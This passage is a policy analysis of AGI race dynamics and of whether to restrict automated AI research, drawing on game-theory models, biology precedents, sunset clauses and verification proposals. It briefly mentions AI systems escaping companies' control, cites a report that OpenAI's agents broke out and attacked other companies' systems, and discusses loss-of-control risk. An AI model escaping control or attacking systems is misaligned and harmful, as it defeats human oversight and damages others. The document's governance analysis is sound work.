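*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result by letting each country choose whether to race at all. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c from the added danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to come first.

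Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

If its rival holds back, a country gains by accelerating only if c is below 24. In general, the limit is (0.5 − x) × (A − B). When c is below the limit, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does and both end up worse off than if they had held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing in this form, with a payoff of 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. When c is above the limit, a country that trusts its rival to hold back wants to do the same.

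The right-hand column shows Tan's result that if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 whatever the value of c. Tan therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues about the arithmetic but disagrees with them about what the rival will do. Tan replies that the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is the default. Abraham and colleagues accept that mutual racing remains stable however great the danger, which is why they want ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

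In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the danger is already above the limit. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, a race is likely to end in war between great powers or loss of control, so governments that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma.

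A further model helps to explain when each view is right. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, and think their results might also apply to the US and China. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of full racing speed. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

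- if λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown;
- if λ is above (1 − g) × α, permanent racing is no longer stable;
- between the two, either racing or restraint can last.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger comes from the most advanced system, which is the leader's own. Between the limits, secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

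In Tan's model, by contrast, a country gains no safety by waiting, because its rival deploys at once. A leader several months ahead isn't yet in that position, and Tan allows that if it can verify that its rival is far from ready, it can ignore the pressure to deploy and put safety first. The pressure returns as the rival approaches, and a country that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. The value of waiting is therefore greatest when the rival is furthest behind, and it is gone before the rival catches up.

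### When a lost lead can be regained

A country that loses its lead can regain it. In one of Gan's cases, the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, which waits out the pause. The leader then restarts and still finishes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front and its own research is slow.

A stronger rival would be harder to overtake. Suppose that China is ahead and follows Gan's 18-month path to the end of the takeoff period, while the US has 1.9 times China's research capacity, as Parrack's figures suggest. Better models make research up to ten times as productive over that period, so China's better models counteract the extra US chips. If neither country copies the other, Gan's equations imply that the US gains ground as long as China's advantage is less than log₁₀(1.9), or 28%, of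 the whole capability gain. If the advantage is larger, the US falls further and further behind, as Brose fears.

A 28% advantage is a lead of almost 12 months near the start of the takeoff period but little more than one month at the end, because progress is much faster by then. If better models only doubled research productivity over the period, the US could recover from an advantage of up to 93%. Brose's claim therefore depends on strong self-improvement, which would also leave people the least time to correct dangerous AI.

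Copying China's models and methods would help a country that had fallen behind to catch up, unless China kept them secret, while losing access to chips would make catching up harder. A temporary lead could also become permanent if the country in front used it to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's computing centres.

K depends heavily on these distinctions. Suppose a year's halt has an even chance of letting China overtake, and the lead is worth 100. If every lost lead were permanent, K would be 50. If the US could win back four out of five, K would be 10. A halt before or early in the takeoff period mostly risks a lead that the US could win back if it keeps its chips and researchers. The same halt in the final months could lose the lead for good.

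## Talent, investment and rules that persist: evidence from past restrictions

A restriction could also do lasting damage at home, whatever a rival does. Researchers might leave for good, investors might commit their money elsewhere, and the rule might outlast the reason for it. Each of these would add to K, the expected permanent loss from delay. No government has yet restricted automated AI research, so the evidence below comes from other fields, mostly from four cases in biology, the earliest from 1974.

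### Whether researchers come back

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed, but the limit did not apply to private or state money. It lasted until March 2009.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect on American science by counting papers that cited any of 16 early stem cell articles, because anyone continuing that work would almost have to cite one. They compared US papers with foreign ones, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, another branch of biology that had taken off in the US in 1998 but that the policy did not restrict. By this measure, US output was 51% below its expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below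 from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was too small to detect statistically.

The field recovered while the limit was still in force, largely because some scientists found other money. Researchers at the 25 leading US universities recovered almost completely, but those at other institutions only partly. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Working with foreign partners also helped, and papers with both US and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001.

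A return to the old rate doesn't restore the work that scientists didn't do in the meantime. If each year counts equally, the shortfalls over seven years add up to nearly three years of US output. This is mainly lost time, and the loss becomes permanent only if someone else used that time to gain a lasting advantage.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found less damage. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells published up to 2010 and, after an early lag, found no significant effect on the US total. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers from about 1999 to 2010.

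| Where the authors worked | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem-cell research | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Vakili and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to state governments, which spent $250 million on this research in 2007 alone. But Furman and colleagues point out that little state money had arrived when the recovery began, so private donors and foreign partners probably mattered more at first.

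The bottom row is more worrying for AI. Countries with strict rules, such as Germany and Japan, typically made the research itself illegal, and as a group their share was less than half their share in neighbouring fields. A ban may therefore do much more damage than a funding limit that scientists can work around. But public attitudes may explain part of the gap, and we can't tell from the figures whether these countries would have recovered once they relaxed their rules.

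Neither study followed individual scientists, so neither shows how many left for good. Fred Gage, a stem-cell researcher at the Salk Institute in California, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field, partly because using private money required setting up a separate laboratory. A country's output can recover even if scientists like him never return, as long as others take their place.

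### When the money goes elsewhere

Europe's halt on genetically modified crops went worse. The European Union authorised no new modified plants for sale after October 1998, and in June 1999 several environment ministers agreed to block approvals until a stricter law was ready. Approvals resumed in 2004.

The halt covered sales, and companies could still apply to run field trials. But Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, found that notifications of new trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. There was no comparable fall in the US. A modified crop takes 8 to 12 years to develop, and a company has little reason to start if it doubts it will ever be able to sell the result.

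A survey of 165 institutions supports this explanation. Menrad (2004), in *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*, reports that about two thirds of large companies had cancelled projects on modified organisms in the previous four years, compared with a quarter of university institutes. The universities depended less on future sales. According to the NZ Herald, Menrad warned at the time that the longer the halt went on, the more likely companies would be to move their research out of Europe.

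Field trials never returned to their old level. There were 1,687 notifications between 1991 and 2001, but European Scientist's *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* counts 881 trials from 2002 to about 2020. Testbiotech (2026), a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, reports that companies and institutes now submit very few applications for crops made with the older techniques.

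In 2012, eight years after approvals resumed, the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science division to North Carolina. The division lost about 140 jobs, according to the German broadcaster DW, though BASF planned to move many of them to the US or to other divisions in Europe. The division's president, Peter Eckes, blamed the political climate and the regulatory conditions, but said the company was not leaving Europe completely (ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012)).

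It is hard to say how much of this decline the halt caused. European consumers had turned against modified food, and a company that expects nobody to buy its crops will stop testing them whatever the law says. Respondents in Menrad's survey gave the uncertain market about as much weight as the regulations. Plant biotechnology was already declining in European research in the second half of the 1990s, while every other branch of biotechnology held steady or grew. The decline had other causes too, but the halt may have made it permanent.

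### Rules that outlast their reason

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes tend to persist more than people expect, so changing course later may be difficult and costly. They offer this as a general observation without testing it. The four biology cases are a biased test of the claim because in each, the original halt or limit eventually ended, at least in large part. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often a restriction never ends, though they provide examples of what can replace one.

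The moratorium on recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, ended the soonest. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until the hazards were better understood. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as the feared accidents did not happen.

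The seven-month voluntary moratorium evidently didn't drive scientists or money away from the field. Investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, its scientists and their partners had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978, and US regulators approved the drug in 1982. This evidence is weaker than the stem-cell studies because it has no comparison group, so nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without the moratorium.

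Restrictions on gain-of-function research have been much more persistent. This research makes a virus more contagious or more deadly, usually to learn how a pandemic might begin. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work on bird flu for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding similar work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It set no end date and required a new policy to be ready before funding resumed, which took more than three years.

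The pause affected few projects. The Congressional Research Service counted 18 grants or contracts that received letters about it, whereas the main funding institute awarded 1,008 grants in a single year. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports 21 paused studies, 10 of which later received funding as exceptions.

The pause affected some projects even after it ended. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the US health department's record of its reviews, lists two projects that had to wait until 2019 for funding. Meanwhile, the scientists could spend their grants on other research, which probably made it easier to keep their laboratory teams together.

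Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, describes what came next in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). The health department lifted the pause for its own grants in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review. No other agency set up a review, so the pause remained in force at the others. The health department reviewed only four projects in seven years, which surprised people who had helped write the policy. Yet 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered a survey said their institutions did this kind of research. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or most of the research the policy was meant to cover went unreviewed.

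Virologists also complain that the rules discouraged research that was never dangerous. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), several describe delays to low-risk influenza projects, and one says that scientists now avoid experiments that could matter for public health. Another applied for funding in February 2022 and was refused in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after so long. Unclear rules may be especially hard on students, who can spend two or three years on a topic before enforcement changes.

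These accounts come from people with a stake in the rules, and they don't establish that the field shrank. Troy Sutton, a bird-flu researcher, told his wife during the pause that it might be time to leave academic research, but he opened a laboratory at Penn State in 2017, according to the NZ Herald. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that US-affiliated researchers contributed to about half of the publications it identified in this area and a closely related one between 2000 and mid-2022. Without separate figures for the years before and after 2014, that share can't show what effect the pause had.

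On this evidence, Winter and Bullock are right about regulatory regimes but less so about outright halts. Governments and scientists ended the halts, while the reviews and approval procedures that replaced them lasted much longer. Those procedures may not have outlasted their purpose, though, because a virus that can start a pandemic remains dangerous. The Bush limit persisted for a different reason. A change of president was enough to end it, but that took more than seven years to come, and the timing had little to do with the science.

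### What an end date changes

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review date only requires someone to reconsider the rule, which stays in force if they do nothing. Legislative inertia therefore makes a rule with a review date more likely to last than one with a sunset clause.

Suppose the government in the running example restricts automation for a year, has an even chance of detecting a real danger, and has nothing more to learn after that. There is a 90% chance that it detects no danger and should permit automation. If the rule has no end date, the government has to repeal it. If it has only a 30% chance of doing so each year, starting when the first year ends, the rule lasts another 2.3 years on average. Each extra year loses 5, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 2.33 × 5, or about 10.5.

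A yearly sunset clause ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. If the chance of a needless renewal is 20% each time, the rule lasts an extra three months on average, and the expected loss is about 1.1.

But a sunset clause can end a rule that people still need. There is a 10% chance that the government has detected a real danger. If legislative deadlock then had a 10% chance of preventing renewal, and none of the harm were recoverable, the expected harm would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 300 = 3. The total expected loss would be 4.1, well below 10.5. The clause is better than no end date unless the chance of such a deadlock is above about 31%.

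A review date avoids this danger and could do as well if people took it seriously. The expected loss would fall from 10.5 to 3 if the review doubled the yearly chance of repeal to 60%, but it would stay at 10.5 if the review produced a report that nobody acted on.

Restrictions sometimes outlast their original end dates. Since the mid-1990s, the US has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The ban expires every year because it is part of an annual spending law, but Congress keeps renewing it. The 60-day pause on bird-flu research lasted six times as long as planned, though it was much shorter than the later pause, which had no end date.

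Governments can also put an end date on a permission. Under the European law of 2001, approval to sell a modified crop lasts ten years and then needs renewal. An end date on permissions for automated AI research would make it easier to withdraw one that had turned out badly, but it would give companies less certainty about their investments.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The American limits on stem-cell and virus research applied only to government-funded work. A restriction on automated AI research would bind companies directly, so a researcher couldn't avoid it by finding private funding. In this respect it would be closer to the strict stem-cell laws in Germany and Japan, which is a reason to expect more damage than the US experience suggests.

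AI researchers, however, could do other work without leaving their employers. A company could move them to safety research or have them make existing models cheaper to run, much as the virologists spent their paused grants on other projects. Those who cared only about building the most capable models might still go abroad, and even a few could matter if they took methods that rivals lacked.

The sums are also much larger in AI. Donors could keep a stem-cell institute going with $50 million, but a large AI data centre costs billions, and no university or charity could replace the investors if they withdrew. However, much of the money is already in buildings and chips that can go on serving customers during a pause on research. A data centre is also harder to move across the Atlantic than a headquarters like BASF's.

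New investment is easier to send elsewhere. Investors would want to know whether companies could sell better models after the restriction ended. A pause with a credible end date would preserve most of that prospect, while an open-ended one might affect investors as the European halt affected seed companies. A collapse in demand seems less likely for AI than for modified crops, because AI already has more than a billion users.

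Computing power built up during a pause could make up for some of the lost time. Suppose companies keep tripling their computing power every year, including during a one-year pause. If everything else stays the same, Greenblatt's formula implies that research restarts 1.64 times as fast as when it stopped. The companies then need eight months to make the progress they would have made during the pause. A milestone that was two years away arrives about five months late instead of twelve, and one three years away arrives about three months late.

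If the pause stops companies from adding chips, both milestones arrive a full year late. Investors' confidence therefore affects how late the milestones arrive as well as the chance of a permanent loss. Adding chips also has a drawback for safety, because evaluators then get eight months to study progress that would otherwise have taken twelve.

Biology may be most misleading as a guide to how much time AI research would have to recover. American stem-cell research took about six years to close its gap. If an 18-month AI takeoff occurred during a similar recovery, a setback that would be temporary in biology could last until the contest was over.

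### What this implies for K

If a restriction lasts a year or less, the loss of talent and capital probably adds little to K, provided that people believe the restriction will end and researchers have other useful work. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest precedent, and the stem-cell field recovered from a much longer restriction. An open-ended restriction that made investors doubt they could ever sell better models would be more dangerous, though the only example is the European case, where consumers had also turned against the product.

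Suppose that losing much of the domestic AI industry would cost 100. We can't derive a probability from four cases, but as a guess, a one-year restriction with a sunset clause might have a 3% chance of causing that loss and an open-ended one a 15% chance. With the clause, this risk adds 3 to K, and the risk that the rule lasts too long or lapses too soon adds about 4, for a total of about 7. Without the clause, the risk of losing the industry adds 15 and the risk that the rule lasts too long adds 10.5, for a total of about 25.5.

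With an even chance of detecting the danger and no recoverable harm, a restriction is justified only if K is below 25. The open-ended rule fails this test even if the US lead over its rivals is completely safe. The rule with a sunset clause passes as long as any further expected loss is below about 18. The expected loss from a year's halt would be 10 if the US could win back four out of five lost leads, which is within that limit, but 50 if every lost lead were permanent, which is not.

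## Preparing to restrict without restricting yet

A one-year restriction with a sunset clause might have an expected permanent loss, K, of about 17, made up of 7 at home and 10 from the risk to the US lead. A government could avoid most of this loss by letting automated AI research continue while it builds the ability to restrict it later. It would be buying an option, which has:

- a price, mostly public money and officials' time, plus some burden on companies;
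- an expiry date, after which a restriction would come too late to avert much harm;
- a cost of exercise, which is whatever the restriction loses once the government imposes it;
- a condition for exercise, which in the running example is evidence that raises the chance of danger above 25%.

Unlike the holder of a share option, who has a contract that courts will enforce, a government has no guarantee that it will be able or willing to restrict AI research when the time comes.

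In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, and distinguishes this from the ability to judge the risk. In the running example, better judgment of risk raises the detection chance, r, and a stronger ability to hold back development raises the recoverable share, u.

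### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, argues for this strategy from four assumptions:

1. AI may, within ten years, change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
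4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

A government has reason to start preparing now because it needs time to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to share information and draft flexible powers. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

Winter and Bullock want companies to report on their most advanced models, and they want governments to protect whistleblowers, test models, hire specialists and help companies secure their model weights. They expect these measures to place a negligible burden on innovation. This is convincing for reporting, since by their account a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, but they admit that audits are more burdensome. They think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation,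 because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. They also favor almost unlimited political effort, but effort that a government uses on preparation may not be available later for a restriction.

A government can also give up the option to restrict later. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passes few laws, only 27 in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state rules that the ban blocked.

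The condition that triggers a restriction can also go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its leading system. Winter and Bullock would therefore let a regulator update such definitions, though this gives unelected officials more power.

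### What to buy first

IFP proposed 23 preparatory measures in August 2026 and gave five criteria for choosing them. A measure should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
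- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Measures that meet these criteria have a K close to zero. IFP proposes pacing automated research only if it crosses a risk threshold. The government would then consider giving companies incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research, protective technology or serving customers. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate dangerously could accept such a plan, because they expect it never to take effect. But IFP leaves the thresholds to be written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, so there is no agreement yet on when to exercise the option.

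The costs are low for an industry in which a single data centre can cost billions. IFP proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, and cites an estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre as a proof of concept. The government already has some capacity. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, said in May that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But large gaps remain. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken out and attacked other companies' systems.

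Some of IFP's measures would postpone the option's expiry. IFP estimates the US lead over China at about eight months, and thinks tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, combined with action against distillation, could at best extend it to more than two years. A longer lead would also lower K. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses would let society tolerate more capable AI before needing a restriction.

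### Verification

In an agreement between rivals, each side needs a way to verify what the other does with its chips. Without better verification technology, governments would have to rely on mass inspections or shut down data centres, and IFP warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Better technology would make the option to restrict less disruptive to exercise, because governments could limit the dangerous work and leave the rest alone.

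Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work it is doing, or rerun a small sample of its computations. A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these methods is mature, and by IFP's count barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. IFP suggests that the US and China discuss guidelines and verification methods in their existing talks. This would make an agreement possible later without committing either side to one now.

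Governments can begin with domestic verification. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. If companies had already tested such a system, legislators could write a workable limit more quickly.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips needs something like verified disclosure of how compute is allocated, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Such disclosure would also let a government slow research on algorithms. The power to stop only training runs is a weaker option than it appears, because better algorithms accumulate during the delay and AI may advance suddenly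 when training resumes. A rival could also steal the algorithms before then.

### Trying restrictions out

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already restrict frontier development with essentially no further preparation. This seems to contradict Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption, but the restriction available today is crude, and preparation would make it less disruptive and more effective. Leicht (2026) predicts in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that politicians without a better method will shut down a lab or two or ban new models.

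The group therefore wants to start with pilots. A government could require companies to use about 5% of their computing power for published safety research, a share small enough that little harm would result if they used all of it to make models more capable. It could then adjust the publication rules until they worked, and raise the share to perhaps 25%. Regulators would learn how to run such a rule, and the precedent would make a stricter one easier to introduce. A more cautious government could pilot only the verification, without setting a limit.

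Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a pilot of this sort. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Lifland also values the wait as practice.

### When preparation is enough

Suppose that without preparation, r is 0.3 and u is 0.2 in the running example. Preparation costs 1 and raises r to 0.6. Restricting automation for a year loses 5 through delay and has a K of 17, while preparation alone has a K of zero. A government that restricts automation gets a second chance to detect the danger after it lifts the restriction. The table compares a case where preparation also raises u to 0.8 with one where u stays at 0.2 whatever the government does. In both cases, the new capacity is available at once.

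| Choice | u rises to 0.8 | u stays at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit, without preparing | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| Restrict for a year, without preparing | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Permit and prepare | 47.8 | 26.2 |
| Restrict for a year and prepare | 44.5 | 35.9 |

If preparation raises u to 0.8, permitting automation and preparing is worth 20 + 60 × 0.6 × 0.8 − 1 = 47.8, about twice as much as permitting it unprepared. Adding a restriction would give more protection, but not enough to make up for the 22 it loses. The restriction would be worth adding only if K were below about 14.

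If u stays at 0.2, preparation adds only 2.6 to the value of permitting, because the government is twice as likely to recognise the danger but still can't do much about it. Better detection is worth far more during a restriction, so restricting and preparing is the best choice in this case. With these numbers, preparation without a restriction is the best choice only if it raises u above about 0.65.

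Preparation might fail to raise u. Inspectors can't recall a stolen model, and a tested procedure for restricting companies won't stop AI systems that have already escaped the companies' control. A fast takeoff could leave even a well-prepared government too little time to react. Security against theft can still help in these cases, but only if it is in place before the danger appears.

### If someone misuses the capacity

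Officials who have the power to restrict AI may use it too early, or against their opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that elected bodies can oversee the agencies, and that reporting rules and tests mostly give a government information, with little power to coerce. They deliberately left emergency powers off their list. They think the Pentagon abused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, but note that a government might need them in a real emergency.

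Oversight is difficult when the rules are secret. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models and that only selected companies would know the details. Winter and Bullock's reply is therefore stronger for published rules than for the system the US is building.

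The risk of misuse means that K isn't quite zero for preparation. In the running example, if u rises to 0.8, preparation would be a mistake only if the expected loss from misuse were more than 24. If u stays at 0.2, an expected loss of 3 would be enough.

### If the government never uses it

A government may prepare well and then fail to act, because it changes its mind or recognises the milestone too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares conditional restrictions to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. Westover adds that other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now requires sacrifice and so shows that the promise is serious.

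Suppose the government imposes a restriction after only half of the warnings that call for one. Permitting and preparing is then worth 33.4 instead of 47.8, even if preparation raises u to 0.8. Restricting and preparing is worth 38.8, because a government that gets bad news during a restriction only has to leave it in place. Permitting and preparing is better only if the government would restrict after more than about 81% of such warnings.

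A law that takes effect automatically at a set threshold would help, but somebody has to decide when AI has reached the threshold. Bullock (2026) concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so assessors will have to rely on contestable judgments while companies press them to approve it. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it doesn't solve this problem.

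Leicht is less worried that the government will do nothing, and expects both Congress and the executive to be willing to constrain AI progress very soon, with or without a deal with China. If Leicht is right, preparation would mainly help by making the eventual restriction better.

### If the option expires first

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption can also count against their strategy. If capacity takes years to build and the Automated Coder arrives in 2027, the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median dates, much of the capacity will come too late.

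Many people who want AI development to stop also want governments to prepare. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that countries should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, even before they agree that a halt is necessary. Lifland would pause first, because a pause provides time to prepare and shows China that the US is serious. Larsen and Dean make a similar case for capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay the sharpest acceleration by a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

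Suppose the capacity in the running example takes a year to build and would raise the detection chance u from 0.3 to 0.8. If the government restricts automation during that year, its detection chance stays at 0.3 until the capacity is ready, and restricting is worth 35.2. If it permits automation while it prepares, permitting is worth 47.8 if the capacity is ready before the danger appears and 22.6 if it isn't. Preparing without restricting is therefore better only if the chance of being ready in time is above about 50%. People who expect the danger in 2027 and people who expect it in 2030 could agree on all the other numbers and still disagree about whether to restrict now.

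Winter and Bullock think sweeping restrictions have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so they advise anyone who wants a pause to support preparation in the meantime. This is good advice as long as preparation doesn't become an excuse for refusing a restriction that legislators would otherwise have passed.

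## Which irreversibility should weigh more

A government that can restrict automated AI research still has to decide whether to do so, and each choice risks a different permanent loss. It could compare the expected size of the two losses, or it could give priority to one concern, such as avoiding the graver loss, keeping the national lead, or preventing the immediate loss of benefits and lives from a delay.

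### Comparing the expected losses

Someone who gives neither irreversibility priority assumes that both losses can be measured on one scale, at least roughly, and that people can estimate how much a restriction changes the chance of each. They also assume that permanence matters only because it makes a loss larger and rules out a later correction. The rule for two irreversibilities already counts both effects, so giving either loss extra priority would count its permanence twice.

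In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) accepts that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs only one way. Calling a loss irreversible therefore doesn't show how much it matters. Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversibility usually mean either option value, which justifies paying extra to keep choices open, or the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species.

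Irreplaceable losses are hard to compare on a common scale. Losing control of AI permanently differs in kind from falling behind China, and it seems odd to express one as a fraction of the other. But Sunstein doesn't treat irreplaceable things as infinitely valuable, and notes that people do put a price on the risk of losing them. Despite the difference in kind, a government can still ask how much of one risk it would accept to reduce the other. Whatever it does will imply an answer, even if it never does the calculation.

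### Putting the graver loss first

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein also argued for special treatment of the worst harms and proposed two principles. If regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. They should also take special precautions against the worst case when a harm could be catastrophic, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

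Applied to automated AI research, the argument has three premises:

1. Losing control of AI would be worse, and more permanent, than losing the lead.
2. A government should reduce the chance of the worse loss first, even if this greatly increases the chance of the other.
3. A restriction reduces the chance of losing control.

The first premise is plausible, since a country that falls behind still exists and may catch up, though someone who expects a rival to dominate the world permanently might reasonably disagree. The third premise is true only if the restriction lowers the total danger from everyone's AI. In Gan's model of two racing countries, a badly timed rule can raise that danger.

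The second premise is too strong. A government that followed it strictly would accept the certain loss of its lead to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. It could instead give catastrophe extra weight, for example by counting it as twice as bad, but it would then be comparing expected losses again, with a larger loss assigned to catastrophe.

The best objection to giving one irreversibility strict priority over the other comes from Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Sunstein rejects the strong form of that principle, which demands regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argues that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In automated AI research, a restriction that lets a less careful rival take the lead risks the same catastrophe it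 was meant to prevent.

A defender can reply that this is a problem only when it is unclear which choice has the higher total risk of catastrophe, and that the principle does favour a restriction that clearly lowers that risk. This is correct, but it requires an estimate of how much the restriction changes the risk, and comparing expected losses requires the same estimate. Sunstein's milder principle of paying for an option also requires one, because the option is worth only so much. The worry about human judgment is a stronger argument. If people underrate rare disasters, officials should calculate the expected loss explicitly instead of relying on intuition.

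### Protecting the lead first

The AI Futures Project calls the US lead "breathing room" that the country can use to slow down without losing to China. If the lead is a limited amount of time, a government might want to save it, because any later restriction will use up some of that same time.

The argument for saving the lead makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a month of lead spent now is gone, but a month's delay uses up less than a month of lead, because it leaves a rival less to copy. The second is that a month will be worth more later, when people know more and have better AI to help with safety research, but a government can wait too long. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard at the end of a full-speed takeoff reaches 1.20 a month. Holding the final model still for a month at that hazard would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

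The same model can be used to put a value on each month of lead. Gan represents the AI Futures Project's careful scenario as a pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month. After a pause of m months, the cumulative hazard is

H = 0.00235 × (1 − e^(−0.0861m))/0.0861 + 1.386 × e^(−0.0861m)

The first term is the danger from the existing model during the pause, and the second is the danger that remains afterwards. With no pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A four-month pause lowers it to 63%, an eight-month pause to 51% and a twelve-month pause to 40%. Each month of lead used for the pause therefore lowers the chance by about three percentage points.

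These figures suggest the main objection to protecting the entire lead, which is that a lead provides none of this safety unless it is used to slow down. The usual reply is that a lead has other uses, such as protection against foreign domination and, perhaps most valuable, bargaining power. The AI Futures Project thinks that the US can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone, whereas an international agreement could add years and potentially decades. A government that wants such an agreement therefore has reason to keep some of its lead for the talks. This is a reason to count the lead at its full value when comparing losses, but it doesn't justify refusing to give up any of it.

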